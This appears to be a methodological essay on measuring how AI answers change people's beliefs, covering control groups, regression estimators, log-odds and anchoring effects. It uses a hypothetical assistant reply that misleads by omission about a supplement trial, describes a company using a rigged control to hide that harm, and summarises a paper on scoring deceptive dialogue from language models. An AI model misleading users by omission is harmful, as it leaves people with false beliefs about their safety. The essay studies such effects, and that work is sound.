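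Each participant had a 50 percent chance of talking to a Google Gemini model instructed to argue against their theory. A quarter of participants debated with the same model whether cats or dogs make better companions. The remaining quarter read 15 fact-checked statements about the event, with citations to news organizations. The table gives the effect of the debunking conversation against each control, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

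| Belief | Compared with the chat about pets | Compared with the list of facts |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own theory about the Trump shooting | −7.0 | −5.6 |
| The participant's own theory about the Kirk shooting | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| There was a cover-up or conspiracy around the Trump shooting | −7.0 | −3.2 (could be chance) |
| There was a cover-up or conspiracy around the Kirk shooting | −7.5 | −5.9 |
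| Trust in the official explanation of the Kirk shooting | +5.1 | +2.2 (could be chance) |

The gap between the two columns is the effect of the list. It was only 1.0 to 1.4 points for participants' own theories, but 2.9 points for trust in the official explanation of the Kirk shooting, more than half of the conversation's effect. The researchers would have concluded that the AI increased trust in the official explanation if their only control had been the chat about pets, but they would have found no clear effect if it had been the list.

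The AI probably did better on people's own theories because it could respond to the particular theory, while the list was the same for everyone who read it. But the comparison doesn't show which feature of the conversation mattered. The conversation lasted about seven minutes on average and required at least five exchanges, and the model could use arguments that weren't on the list.

People were also more likely to abandon the debunking conversation. In the Trump experiment, 32 participants quit it, 3 quit the chat about pets, and none quit the list. Costello and colleagues kept these people in their main analysis and assumed their beliefs had not changed. They also recalculated the results under the worst assumptions about who had left. Under those assumptions, the debunking conversation's advantage over the list in the Trump experiment could have been due to chance, but the Kirk results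 held up.

A list of facts can fail as a control when the answer misleads by omission. Suppose the experimenters turned the reply about the supplement into a list: "The manufacturer ran a trial. The trial reported no interactions." Its readers could draw the same false inference as readers of the original reply. The two groups might then report similar credences, and the experimenters could wrongly conclude that the reply was harmless. Adding the omitted fact, that nobody in the trial was taking blood pressure tablets, would turn the list into a corrected version of the reply.

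### Encyclopedia texts and opposed answers

An encyclopedia text is a useful comparison if people would otherwise have looked the matter up, and one experiment described later uses Wikipedia this way. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that whether political persuasion by AI leaves people better informed depends on how accurate the AI is compared with what those people would otherwise have read or heard.

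Comparing people who read the AI's answer with people who read an encyclopedia can hide an error that both sources share. If both groups assign a false claim a probability of 55 percent, the difference between them is zero, just as it would be if both assigned it 5 percent. Researchers need a third group that reads neither text to tell whether the two sources misled people equally or informed them equally.

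Comparing two opposed answers, such as those from the chatbots with opposite political instructions in a later section, produces a larger difference than comparing either one with a neutral control. This makes an effect easier to detect, but researchers can't tell how much of it each answer caused. The gap is 12 points if one answer raises credence by 10 points and the other lowers it by 2, but also if the first raises it by 2 and the second lowers it by 10. If the target claim is false, the first answer is much more misleading in the first case than in the second.

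### Ten magazine ads

Russo and colleagues explained why a control group that sees nothing may not be enough. They chose ten ads from American magazines published between 1975 and 1978. Each ad made or implied a false claim that the researchers could correct without removing the ad's main selling point.

The researchers recruited 100 people through parent-teacher associations, churches and women's organizations in the Chicago area. One declined to take part because her husband worked in advertising. They excluded another 17 who had trouble reading four or more of the ads, which left 82 people in four groups.

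For each ad, one group saw the original, one saw a corrected version, and one answered the questions without seeing the ad. The fourth group saw other variations. The groups switched roles from ad to ad so that one group's peculiarities would not always affect the same condition.

The researchers corrected the printed ads by pasting typewritten text over them, which made the ads look amateurish. They therefore retyped parts of the originals too, without changing the words, so that both versions looked equally altered. To check that the retyping had not affected people's beliefs, they also showed untouched copies of four of the ads and found no significant difference.

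Participants looked at each ad for 30 to 90 seconds and answered a simple question about it, with a ten-cent bonus for a correct answer. After seeing all the ads, they answered questions about the products. The researchers asked these questions only once and relied entirely on differences between groups. They also counted how many people held a false belief instead of asking for probabilities. The table gives the percentage who held a false belief, with the number of respondents in brackets.

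| Product | False belief | Original ad | No ad | Corrected ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dole bananas | A banana has fewer than 100 calories | 92 (26) | 44 (36) | 20 (20) |
| Chevrolet Nova | The car in the picture costs less than it does | 65 (20) | 0 (17) | 16 (19) |
| Carlton cigarettes | The brand with the second-lowest tar has more than 1 milligram | 92 (25) | 94 (18) | 40 (19) |
| Diet Imperial margarine | It can replace ordinary margarine in cooking | 100 (20) | 85 (26) | 24 (17) |
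| Granola Bar | It is much more nutritious than it is | 82 (17) | 87 (15) | 56 (16) |

The Dole ad said that a banana has about 85 calories, although a medium-sized one has 101. Seeing the ad more than doubled the share of people who underestimated the calories. Half of those who saw it answered exactly 85, compared with 1 of the 36 who hadn't seen it, so they almost certainly got the number from the ad. Russo and colleagues call an ad *incrementally misleading* if more people hold the false belief after seeing it than without seeing it. Only the Dole and Chevrolet ads were incrementally misleading.

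The Carlton ad is closer to the supplement example because it misled by implication alone. It truthfully said that Carlton had the least tar, and it listed six rival brands with 5 to 12 milligrams, figures the researchers did not dispute. But the advertiser left out the brands closest to Carlton in tar, including Now, which had only 1 milligram. A reader would naturally assume that the list showed Carlton's nearest competitors, and that switching to any other brand would mean inhaling at least five times as much tar.

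Nearly everyone held the false belief, whether or not they had seen the Carlton ad, so the comparison with the no-ad control suggested that the ad had not caused it. When the researchers changed the list to the six rivals that really were lowest in tar, the share of people with the false belief fell to 40 percent, and the average estimate for the second-lowest brand fell from 4.5 to 1.9 milligrams.

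Russo and colleagues call an ad *exploitively misleading* if it takes advantage of a false belief that people already hold. They argue that changing people's beliefs is difficult and expensive, so it is often easier for an advertiser to build on a misconception. An ad fails their test if the false belief is more common after people see the original ad than after they see a corrected one. Six ads failed, including the two that had failed the first test. One of the six was for the breakfast drink Tang, where 40 percent of people held the false belief after the original ad, 39 percent without any ad and 12 percent after the corrected one.

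### What a corrected version measures

A corrected version catches more misleading answers partly because it can teach people something. Suppose people who see no answer give the claim about the supplement trial an average of 40 percent, and readers of the original reply give it 55. Readers of a corrected reply, which adds that nobody in the trial was taking blood pressure tablets, give it 10. The gap between the two replies has two parts:

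*original − corrected = (original − no answer) + (no answer − corrected)*

55 − 10 = (55 − 40) + (40 − 10) = 15 + 30

Only the first part, 15 points, is the belief shift. The other 30 points are false belief that people already had and that a better reply would have removed. The two parts were 48 and 24 percentage points for the Dole ad and −2 and 54 for the Carlton ad, so the entire Carlton gap came from what people learned from the corrected ad.

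Advertisers might object that this standard forces them to educate the public. Russo and colleagues reply that regulators often do require such information, as with warnings on medicines, and that the decision in each case depends on how much harm the false belief does. The objection is weaker for an AI assistant, since the user has asked it a question. If she already assumed that the trial included people like her, an assistant that doesn't correct her has failed her, even if its reply made her no more confident.

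Researchers can limit how much readers learn from the corrected version. In the Granola Bar ad, Russo and colleagues only deleted the word "wholesome". They considered this the more cautious kind of test, because saying nothing should reduce a false belief less than stating the truth. Deletion is not always possible. The Diet Imperial ad never said that the margarine was suitable for cooking, so the researchers had to add "Do not use in baking." The supplement reply has the same problem. One solution is a blocked version, which cancels the inference without supplying the truth.

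A correction can also remove too much. If the experimenters replaced the whole supplement reply with "I don't know", fewer people would hold the false belief, but readers would also learn nothing about the trial. Russo and colleagues checked for this problem by asking about a legitimate claim in each ad, such as Carlton having the least tar. On average, 73 percent of people answered these questions correctly whether they had seen the original or the corrected ads, compared with 44 percent of people who had seen no ad. The corrected ads were therefore as persuasive as the originals on these claims, though the researchers tested only one per ad.

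Sometimes correcting the false belief necessarily weakens the true one. Russo and colleagues imagine a new painkiller that relieves every common pain except one. The better an ad convinces people that the drug is powerful, the more of them will assume it works for the exception too, even if the ad includes a clear disclaimer. The researchers advise against using the corrected-ad test when two beliefs are linked like this, because the regulator must then weigh the harm of the false belief against the benefit of the true one.

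The study's greatest weakness is its small groups, most of which had 15 to 26 people. Of the people who saw the original ad for Kellogg's cereal, 88 percent held the false belief, compared with 60 percent of those who saw no ad. Even that gap of 28 percentage points was not statistically significant. Comparisons with the no-ad group could detect only very large effects, which may be part of why they flagged only two ads.

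Some of the positive results are also weak. The Granola Bar percentages correspond to 14 of 17 people after the original ad and 9 of 16 after the corrected one. Russo and colleagues call this difference significant at the 5 percent level, but by a standard chi-square test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 10 percent of the time. The corrected ad also left fewer people misinformed than no ad did, which is odd because deleting "wholesome" could not have taught anyone how little nutrition the bars contained. The Carlton and Dole results are much stronger because their gaps were two to three times as large.

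A correction that doesn't reduce a false belief is also hard to interpret. The corrected Kellogg's ad left 92 percent of people with the false belief, slightly more than the original did. Russo and colleagues had evidence that the correction was ineffective, but without that evidence, the result could also have meant that the original did no harm. An experimenter who finds no difference between an AI's answer and its corrected version should check whether readers noticed the correction.

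### Control ads in court

American regulators and companies have argued over control conditions for decades, because the outcome of a case can depend on them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, often considers *copy tests*, surveys in which people see an ad and say what message they took from it. Andrews and Maronick describe one such dispute in *Advertising Research Issues From FTC Versus Stouffer Foods Corporation*. Both had worked for the FTC, and Maronick was still advising it.

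Stouffer advertised its Lean Cuisine frozen meals as having "always less than 1 gram of sodium per entree". In 1991, the FTC accused the company of falsely implying that the meals were low in sodium. Food labels usually give sodium in milligrams, and Stouffer disclosed only in small print that one gram is 1,000 milligrams. The company replied that its ads claimed a reduction in sodium, not that the amount was low.

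The FTC's survey had no control ad. When people described in their own words what the ads conveyed, 43 to 60 percent mentioned low sodium, and only 5 to 14 percent mentioned less or reduced sodium. To catch people who say yes to everything, the survey also included a question about sugar, which the ads did not mention. Researchers can subtract the share who say yes to the sugar question from the share who say yes to the sodium question. This corrects for careless agreement, but not for what people already believed about sodium.

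Stouffer objected that people might have thought Lean Cuisine was low in sodium before they saw the ads. The commission accepted that this could have biased the results but said Stouffer had not shown that it did. Testimony indicated that consumers believed the meals were high in sodium. The commission ruled against Stouffer in 1994 and said that its earlier decisions did not require a control ad for open-ended questions.

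That ruling is easier to defend for a copy test than for an experiment on credence. A copy test mainly measures what an ad conveys, which people can judge by looking at the ad. If researchers asked whether the meals really are low in sodium, people's answers would also depend on what they had already heard about the brand, so the researchers would need a control group to isolate the ad's effect.

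Andrews and Maronick describe three common kinds of control in these cases, each with a weakness. Researchers can remove only the disputed claim from the ad, but sometimes almost everything else in the ad supports the claim, including the product's name. In an earlier case, 17 percent of people who saw an ad for Aspercreme, a pain-relief cream, thought it contained aspirin, while only 1 percent of people who saw a competing product's ad thought that product did.

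Researchers can instead show a different ad for the same brand as a control. In a case about Kraft cheese slices, between 0 and 30 percent of people who saw such an ad took the disputed claims from it, compared with 47 to 74 percent of those who saw the disputed ads. However, people may read a claim into the control ad because they remember it from the disputed one.

The third option is to show no ad, which works badly if most people have already seen the campaign. Kraft's campaign, for example, reached 95 percent of Americans an average of nine times each in 1985. The control group would already hold whatever beliefs the campaign had created, so the measured difference would understate the campaign's effect. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing a supplement, but they may face it when they test answers about a real product.

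Stouffer's own survey did include a control ad, from which the company had removed the disputed claim. The judge who first heard the case found that this version still contained elements likely to suggest low sodium and still presented the meals as sensible, healthy food. He called it "a control that assured the outcome". If both ads give the same impression, people will respond to them the same way, and the survey will find no effect however misleading the original is.

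The same thing could happen with an AI's answer. A company testing the supplement reply might remove the statement about interactions and show the control group, "The manufacturer has tested this supplement in a trial." Someone who had asked about blood pressure tablets might still infer that the trial included people taking them. The company would then find little difference between the two groups and could report that its assistant's wording did no harm. It could catch the mistake by adding a third group that saw no reply, because both groups of readers would give the false claim a higher probability than the third group would.

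## From two estimates to a measured shift

An experiment with a control group produces four averages: the credence of the people who read the answer and that of the control group, each measured before and after the reading. Researchers can calculate the belief shift from these averages in three ways. The results agree if both groups start with the same average credence, but random assignment rarely makes the starting averages equal.

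### Three estimators

Suppose the experimenters test the supplement reply on two small groups, and only one group will read it. By chance, that group already thinks it more likely than the other group does that the trial included people taking blood pressure tablets. The figures are invented.

| Group | Average baseline | Average later credence | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the reply | 45 | 58 | +13 |
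| Control | 35 | 37 | +2 |

The simplest estimator uses only the later credences:

*difference in later credences = 58 − 37 = 21 points*

Researchers can also compare how far each group moved, using what statisticians call *change scores*:

*difference in change scores = 13 − 2 = 11 points*

Or they can use a regression, which fits a line to the answers of all the participants:

*later credence = a + b × baseline + s × group*

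Here *group* is 1 for someone who read the reply and 0 for someone who didn't. The slope *b* is how much of a one-point gap between two people's baselines remains, on average, at the second estimate. The coefficient *s* is the estimated belief shift, the gap in later credence between a reader and a control participant who started from the same baseline. If *b* is 0.6, the readers' 10-point head start accounts for 6 of the 21 points between the groups:

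*s = difference in later credences − b × difference in baselines*

= 21 − 0.6 × 10 = 15 points

Setting *b* to 0 in this formula gives the difference in later credences, and setting it to 1 gives the difference in change scores. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes both as special cases of the regression. Comparing later credences assumes the head start would have vanished by the second question, while comparing change scores assumes it would have lasted in full. Because of regression to the mean, a head start usually shrinks without vanishing. The invented figures come from a population with an average of 40, in which people who start at 45 would say 43 the second time if they read nothing. The readers said 58, so the reply raised their credence by 15 points, which matches the regression estimate.

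The same problem occurred in a medical trial. *Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements* (Vickers and Altman, 2001) reanalyzed an experiment in which 52 patients with shoulder pain received real or sham acupuncture. The real acupuncture group happened to start with better scores on a 100-point scale of pain and function, so the original researchers understated the benefit by comparing change scores. The regression gave a slope of 0.71 and an effect of 12.7 points. It predicted that a patient who started at 50 would reach 72.2 after real acupuncture and 59.5 after the sham.

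If researchers assign people at random, all three estimators are correct on average, because a head start is as likely to favor one group as the other. Siepe and colleagues simulated 10,000 experiments for each of nine combinations of effect size and correlation, with 50 people per group, and found an average error close to zero for all three. The regression is still the best choice because it corrects for the imbalance that occurred and usually needs the fewest participants. Researchers should commit to it before they see the data, because someone free to choose afterward could, in the invented example, report any of three figures between 11 and 21.

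Researchers who prefer to report changes can do so without losing the correction. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, subtract the baseline from both sides of the regression:

*later credence − baseline = a + (b − 1) × baseline + s × group*

The estimated shift *s* is the same as before. Only the slope has changed.

The regression assumes that the reply moves everyone by the same amount, whatever their baseline. This is unlikely near the top of the scale, where a person who starts at 95 can rise by at most 5 points. Researchers can let the slope differ between the groups, which shows whether the reply affected doubters more than believers. They should then report the shift at several baselines as well as the average.

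### Two misleading comparisons

Some researchers test each group's change from baseline separately instead of comparing the groups directly. If the change is significant among readers but not in the control group, they attribute it to the answer. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups*, showed that this procedure can falsely indicate a difference up to 50 percent of the time with two groups and 75 percent with three.

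To see where the 50 percent comes from, suppose the answer has no effect but everyone's credence drifts up a little between the two questions. If the drift gives each group an even chance of a significant result, both groups will show one in a quarter of experiments, and neither will in another quarter. In the remaining half, only one group will show a significant result, even though both drifted by the same amount.

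A different mistake arises when people choose whether to read the answer. In 1967, the statistician Frederick Lord imagined a university that weighs its students in September and again in June. The boys' average weight stays the same, and so does the girls'. One statistician compares the changes and finds no difference between the sexes. Another uses a regression and finds that boys gained more than girls who started at the same weight.

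Both calculations are correct. If a boy and a girl weigh the same in September, he is probably light for a boy and she is probably heavy for a girl. Each tends to move toward the average for their own sex, so he tends to gain weight and she tends to lose it.

The same could happen in a survey that compares people who chose to ask an AI about a supplement with people who didn't. Suppose the first group's average credence in a claim is 60 both times, and the second group's is 40 both times. The difference in change scores is zero, but a regression with a slope of 0.6 gives a difference of 20 − 0.6 × 20 = 8 points. In *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023) argue that neither method is reliable for such data, and that the two methods typically err in opposite directions. Random assignment avoids the problem because both groups then come from the same population.

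### Percentage points and log-odds

All the estimates so far are in percentage points, so a rise from 50 to 60 percent counts the same as a rise from 89 to 99. But the second rise removes a much larger share of the person's doubt. It cuts the chance they give to the claim being false from 11 percent to 1, while the first cuts it only from 50 percent to 40.

*Log-odds* capture this difference. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

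*log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))*

Going from 50 to 60 percent raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, which adds 0.41 to the log-odds. Going from 89 to 99 percent raises the odds from about 8 to 99, which adds 2.50.

The log-odds scale is useful because of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule multiplies a person's odds by a number that depends only on the evidence, namely how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the odds by a number adds that number's logarithm to the log-odds. If the assistant would be three times as likely to give its reply when the trial included people on blood pressure tablets as when it didn't, the reply should add ln 3, or 1.10, to everyone's log-odds.

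| Credence before | Credence after | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 15 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 75 | 25 | 1.10 |
| 90 | 96.4 | 6.4 | 1.10 |

All three people treated the reply as equally strong evidence, but an experimenter who looked only at the change in percentage points might conclude that it had persuaded undecided people four times as well as people who already believed the claim.

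People don't follow Bayes' rule this neatly. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, showed participants a grid of 100 black and white squares and asked for the probability that a randomly chosen square was white. The participants then learned the result of a test that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time, and gave a second estimate. They gave the test more weight when they had seen the grid for only a quarter of a second than when they had up to 30 seconds to count the squares. By Bayes' rule, the same average first estimate and test result should have led to the same average second estimate.

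People's reported probabilities can also drift toward 50 percent as they revise them. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants updated a probability as clues arrived. In a regression on their log-odds, the slope for their earlier beliefs was below 1, which indicates this drift. The participants also overreacted to informative clues. So a change in log-odds measures how strong the evidence would have to be to justify it, but equally strong evidence may not change people's log-odds equally.

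### Reports of 0 and 100

Log-odds are infinite at 100 percent and minus infinity at 0 percent, so a single participant who goes from 90 to 100 percent makes her group's average shift infinite. Leaving such participants out would distort the average if the answer made them certain, because it would remove the participants whom the answer had convinced most.

The usual remedy is to replace 100 with a slightly lower number and 0 with a slightly higher one, but the result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If researchers count 100 as 99, a rise from 90 to 100 adds 2.40 to the log-odds. The same rise adds 3.10 if they count 100 as 99.5, and 4.71 if they count it as 99.9. The participant's answer doesn't show which value is right, because she may have meant that she was certain, or only that she was sure enough to drag the slider to the end.

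Small slips matter more near the ends of the scale too. Clicking on 99 instead of 98 adds 0.70 to a participant's log-odds, while clicking on 51 instead of 50 adds only 0.04. Psychologists who model probability judgments have set limits at the ends of the scale. The model in *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* assumes that people represent probabilities as log-odds, but only within a bounded range.

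The choice of scale can reverse the direction of the average shift. Suppose one person's credence goes from 50% to 65% and another's from 99% to 90%. Their average credence rises by 3 percentage points, but their average log-odds fall by 0.89.

Points are the better scale for the main result because they directly show how much probability readers give to the claim and can handle reports of 0 and 100. Log-odds are better for comparing how strongly answers act as evidence when the claims have very different baselines. They also suit beliefs about rare dangers, where a move from 0.1 to 1 percent is less than one point but makes the danger seem ten times as likely. Recording that change would require a slider with steps finer than whole percentage points. Researchers who report log-odds should choose the replacements for 0 and 100 in advance and show how other choices would change the result.

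### What the average leaves out

An average can hide shifts in opposite directions, so researchers should also count how many people raised their estimates and how many lowered them. The percentages below are invented and illustrate a reply with a small average effect.

| Share of participants who | Read the reply | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose by 10 points or more | 40 | 15 | +25 |
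| Fell by 10 points or more | 27 | 15 | +12 |
| Crossed 50 going up | 20 | 6 | +14 |
| Crossed 50 going down | 12 | 5 | +7 |

These counts need a control group as much as the average does, because 30 percent of the people who didn't read the reply also changed their estimate by at least 10 points.

Even the differences are only net figures. A 14-point difference in upward crossings could mean that the reply caused 14 percent of people to cross, or that it caused 18 percent to cross and stopped 4 percent who otherwise would have.

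Counting how many people cross 50 percent is easy to explain to the public, and it matters if people act on whatever they think is more likely. But the count depends on how close to 50 people start, as it would with a true-or-false question. People who report exactly 50 belong in a separate row. Counting people who move by at least a minimum amount, such as 10 points, depends less on where they start. The minimum should be larger than the gaps that rounding creates, and researchers must choose it in advance so that they can't try several and report the one with the most dramatic result.

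Researchers who know whether a claim is true can tell whether a person moved toward or away from the truth by measuring her *error*, the distance between her credence and the truth. For a false claim, the error is the credence itself, and for a true claim it is 100 minus the credence. To see how often the answer led people away from the truth, researchers can compare the share of people whose error grew by 10 points or more with the same share in the control group. Measuring error also lets them combine results for true and false claims. If an answer raised belief in a false claim and lowered it in a true one, the error would grow both times, but the two changes in credence could cancel out.

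### Toward the AI or against it

Wu and colleagues used the AI's position, rather than the truth, as their reference point. Their 304 American participants each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, before and after reading an AI response to each. The researchers varied how detailed the responses were and how confident they sounded. Low-detail responses gave one fact and one source, while high-detail responses gave at least two of each and several statistics. A language model rewrote the neutral versions to add hedges such as "I'm not sure" or assertions such as "Undoubtedly". The AI was always right about the factual claims, though participants weren't told this, and it took the participant's side on half of the opinions.

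The researchers subtracted 50 from every slider position, so that a positive number meant the participant leaned toward the claim and a negative number meant she leaned against it. They then defined two measures. A *belief switch* occurs when the participant changes sides, which makes the product of her two numbers negative:

*belief switch = 1 if later × first < 0, and 0 otherwise*

Their *belief shift* is the distance she moved toward the AI:

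*belief shift = a × (later − first)*

Here *a* is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. The result is one person's change score, signed according to the AI's position, and it does not include a comparison with a control group.

Wu and colleagues also sorted the responses into five categories. They did this twice, once using the side the AI had actually taken and once using the side the participant thought it had taken.

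| Category | What the participant did | Actual side (% of cases) | Perceived side (% of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Crossed over to the AI's side | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| Reinforcement | Started on the AI's side and became surer | 28.7 | 32.6 |
| Weakening | Stayed on the opposite side but became less sure | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Unchanged | Gave the same number | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Deviation | Moved against the AI | 19.3 | 12.2 |

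The drop in deviations from 19.3 to 12.2 percent suggests that many people who seemed to defy the AI had misread it. Participants got the AI's side wrong in 9.8 percent of cases, and they moved against its actual position in 75 percent of those, compared with 13 percent of the rest. However, some people may have reported that the AI agreed with them because they had already made up their minds, which would also reduce deviations. The AI's actual side is therefore the right basis for measuring a response's effect, though the perceived side helps explain it.

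"Deviation" also suggests a larger change than the formula requires. Any move against the AI counts as a deviation, so a participant who goes from 90 to 89 after the AI agrees with her is in the same category as one who abandons her position. Requiring a minimum change of 5 or 10 points would have separated them.

On average, participants moved 15.4 points toward the AI on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions. They moved 15.6 points after neutral responses, 13.2 after assertive ones and 10.6 after hedged ones. In the researchers' regression, more detailed responses also produced larger shifts, but the paper gives the same average, 11.6, for both levels of detail. At least one of those figures must be wrong, because the averages for the two tasks imply an overall average of about 13. If 11.6 is right for low detail, the figure for high detail should be close to 14.7.

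Assertive responses shifted beliefs more than hedged ones did, but did not clearly make more people switch sides. Wu and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone can strengthen or weaken a belief without overturning it. That is possible, but counting switches could easily miss a real effect, because it records only whether people crossed 50 percent and discards most of the information in their answers.

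### The limits of the design

The study had no group that saw no response, so it can't show how much of the 15.4 or 10.9 points the AI caused. Regression to the mean probably did not inflate these averages. Drift back toward the middle counted as movement toward the AI when the AI disagreed with a participant, and as movement away from it when the AI agreed. The AI agreed with participants on half of the opinions and 63.3 percent of the factual claims, so the drift would roughly cancel out for opinions and slightly reduce the average for facts. It would distort the categories more, because some of the people listed under weakening and deviation may only have drifted. Comparisons between response styles are more reliable, since drift should have affected every style similarly.

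Participants could also see their first estimate marked on the slider when they gave the second. The mark prevents accidental changes by people who have forgotten their number, but it also makes the number easy to repeat, so the share who kept their first estimate, 22.1 percent, might have been lower without it. It also turns the second question into a request to adjust the first answer, and users outside the experiment see no such mark.

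The researchers excluded ten people who scored below 50 percent on the fact-checking task. Because the AI was always right about the facts, people who consistently rejected its answers would tend to score badly, so this rule could remove those the AI had influenced least. With only ten exclusions, the bias is small. If those ten had not moved at all on average, including them would have lowered the average shift on factual claims from 15.4 to 14.9 points. In a study with more exclusions, the same rule could seriously exaggerate the AI's influence.

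### Scoring beliefs against the truth

Wu and colleagues' formula works only if the AI takes a side. The reply about the supplement takes no position on whether the trial included people taking blood pressure tablets, so *a* has no value. A score based on the truth avoids this problem.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, propose such a score, which they call *belief misalignment*. They list the facts that matter in a conversation, such as five features of a house that a seller is describing to a buyer, and mark each as 1 if true and 0 if false. They then add up the distances between the listener's beliefs and the facts:

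*belief misalignment = (total error after − total error before) / number of the speaker's turns*

A positive score means the conversation left the listener further from the truth. Suppose a house is large but has no garage, and a buyer initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to both "It is large" and "It has a garage". Her total error is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. After two remarks from the seller, her probabilities are 0.8 for the size and 0.9 for the garage, so her total error is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. The score is 0.1 / 2 = 0.05. It is close to zero because her error about the size fell by almost as much as her error about the garage rose. Researchers should therefore report the error for each fact as well as the total.

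The listener in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiments was a language model, not a person. Their worked example also treats each belief as either 0 or 1, which would hide a change from 55 to 95 percent. The listener in the example has two false beliefs out of five before a charity worker's appeal and four afterward. One of the four is that the charity is not planning a community kitchen, which a human donor would be unlikely to believe because the worker describes the planned kitchen in her first reply.

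To check the score, the researchers had 20 people rate how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. These ratings had a correlation of 0.788 with belief misalignment, 0.738 with how much the listener's beliefs changed in either direction, and 0.609 with the number of false statements. With only 60 conversations, the difference between the first two correlations could be due to chance. The raters also judged the speaker rather than reporting their own beliefs, so their agreement with the score doesn't show that the model's beliefs changed as a person's would.

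Abdulhai and colleagues recognize that a true statement can mislead. For example, a buyer who is truthfully told that a house has many bathrooms might infer that it also has many bedrooms. They left such connections between facts out of their experiments because human raters would have had trouble judging them reliably. We can therefore learn little from their results about the kind of inference that makes the supplement reply misleading.

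The formula works for human readers if researchers replace the model's guesses with people's credences and subtract the control group's change in error. With one false target claim and one reply, it reduces to the difference in change scores, so a regression on baseline error would again work better when the groups start with different errors.

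## Anchoring and the effect of asking first

Asking for a baseline probability can change how a participant reads the AI's answer or what she reports afterward. Most of the calculations above start from the baseline, so they assume that asking for it has no such effect. A control group that answers the same two questions removes only part of this problem. If the first question makes everyone 3 points more doubtful, comparing the groups cancels that out. But if it changes how people respond to the AI's answer, it distorts only the results of those who read the answer, so subtracting the control group's average doesn't remove the distortion.

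Asking people for a probability before they read the AI's answer can change the probability they report afterward in four ways. The first number can act as an anchor, people may want to look consistent, the question can direct their attention while they read, and it can change what they think the answer is about.

### Staying close to the first number

*Anchoring* is the pull of an earlier or irrelevant number on a later estimate. Suppose a participant says 40, reads the reply about the supplement, and would have said 60 if nobody had asked her before. Instead of judging afresh, she starts from 40, moves up, and stops at 56, a fifth of the way short. A control participant who would have drifted from 40 to 42 stops at 41.6 for the same reason. The measured shift is 56 − 41.6 = 14.4 points, although the true one is 60 − 42 = 18. If *k* is the fraction by which people stop short, then

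*measured shift = (1 − k) × true shift*

Both groups have the same habit, but it affects readers more because they have further to go.

People may also stay near their first number on purpose. In *Information Processing and Commitment*, Falk and Zimmermann (2018) found that people formed less accurate beliefs if they had to write down a first estimate before receiving more information. They attribute this to an internal desire to act consistently. In an experiment from an earlier working paper (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011), other people valued consistency, and participants expected them to. Anonymous answers might therefore relieve the pressure to look consistent to the researchers, but not people's own desire to be consistent.

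Anchoring and consistency pressure both make the measured shift smaller, so researchers can't tell from its size which one is responsible. A number can anchor people no matter who supplied it, while consistency pressure depends on a participant remembering roughly what she said.

### Reading with a question in mind

Participants also learn from the baseline question what to look for. If the assistant mentioned in the second paragraph of a three-paragraph reply that the manufacturer had recruited only healthy volunteers, a user skimming for reassurance might miss it. Someone who had just estimated the chance that the trial included people taking blood pressure tablets would probably notice, so the reply would look less misleading in the experiment than it is in ordinary use.

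The question can affect the control group too. Christiani, Kelly and Morgan raise this concern in *Measuring racial attitudes pre-treatment in survey experiments* about surveys that ask about race before an experiment. If the questions bring racial attitudes to mind for everyone, including the control group, the treatment has less to add. Similarly, the baseline question about the supplement might lead people who never see the reply to wonder who took part in the trial and decide that a manufacturer would surely have included some people on common medicines. If the reply would have given readers the same idea, both groups now have it, and the difference between them shrinks.

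### Changing what the answer seems to be about

The actual reply doesn't include who took part in the trial, so reading it more closely won't help. Asking for a baseline probability can still change what readers infer. An ordinary reader has in mind the user's question, which was whether the supplement is safe to take with blood pressure tablets, so she concludes that the trial included people taking them.

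A participant who has just answered the baseline question is also wondering whether the trial included the kind of people it asks about. The statement that no interactions were reported is an evasive answer to that. A helpful assistant that knew such people had taken part would have said so, so the omission suggests that they hadn't or that the assistant didn't know. The participant may notice this gap, which an ordinary user would have filled in without thinking.

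A reply that would raise the average credence from 40 to 55 among people who had not answered the baseline question might raise it only to 44 among people who had. The experimenters would report a shift of 4 points and might call the reply nearly harmless. Asking the baseline question would have weakened the implicature they set out to measure, and the resulting error would be largest for the answers that mislead most subtly.

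The baseline question could also have the opposite effect. Without it, some readers would have come away with a vague sense that the supplement was safe and never thought about who took part in the trial. The question gives these readers a specific idea, which the reply then seems to confirm. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone which group of readers is larger.

Repeating the question can also change its meaning. McDonald and Hanmer point out in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* (2023) that people may assume a survey wouldn't ask for the same information twice, and so may think the second question is about the argument they have just read instead of the policy. Similarly, a participant in the supplement experiment might take the second question to mean "Does the reply show that the trial included people taking blood pressure tablets?" She could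 then answer 10 because the reply doesn't show this, even though she believes the trial probably did include them. Asking participants to report their own opinion, whatever its source, would reduce this misunderstanding.

### Experiments that vary whether people answer first

Researchers can measure the combined size of these effects by asking a random half of participants for a baseline and comparing the two halves' results. Political scientists have done this because they hoped baselines would let them use smaller samples. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) ran six such studies in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*. They found that experiments tended to give the same results with or without a baseline, and they encouraged their colleagues to use baselines.

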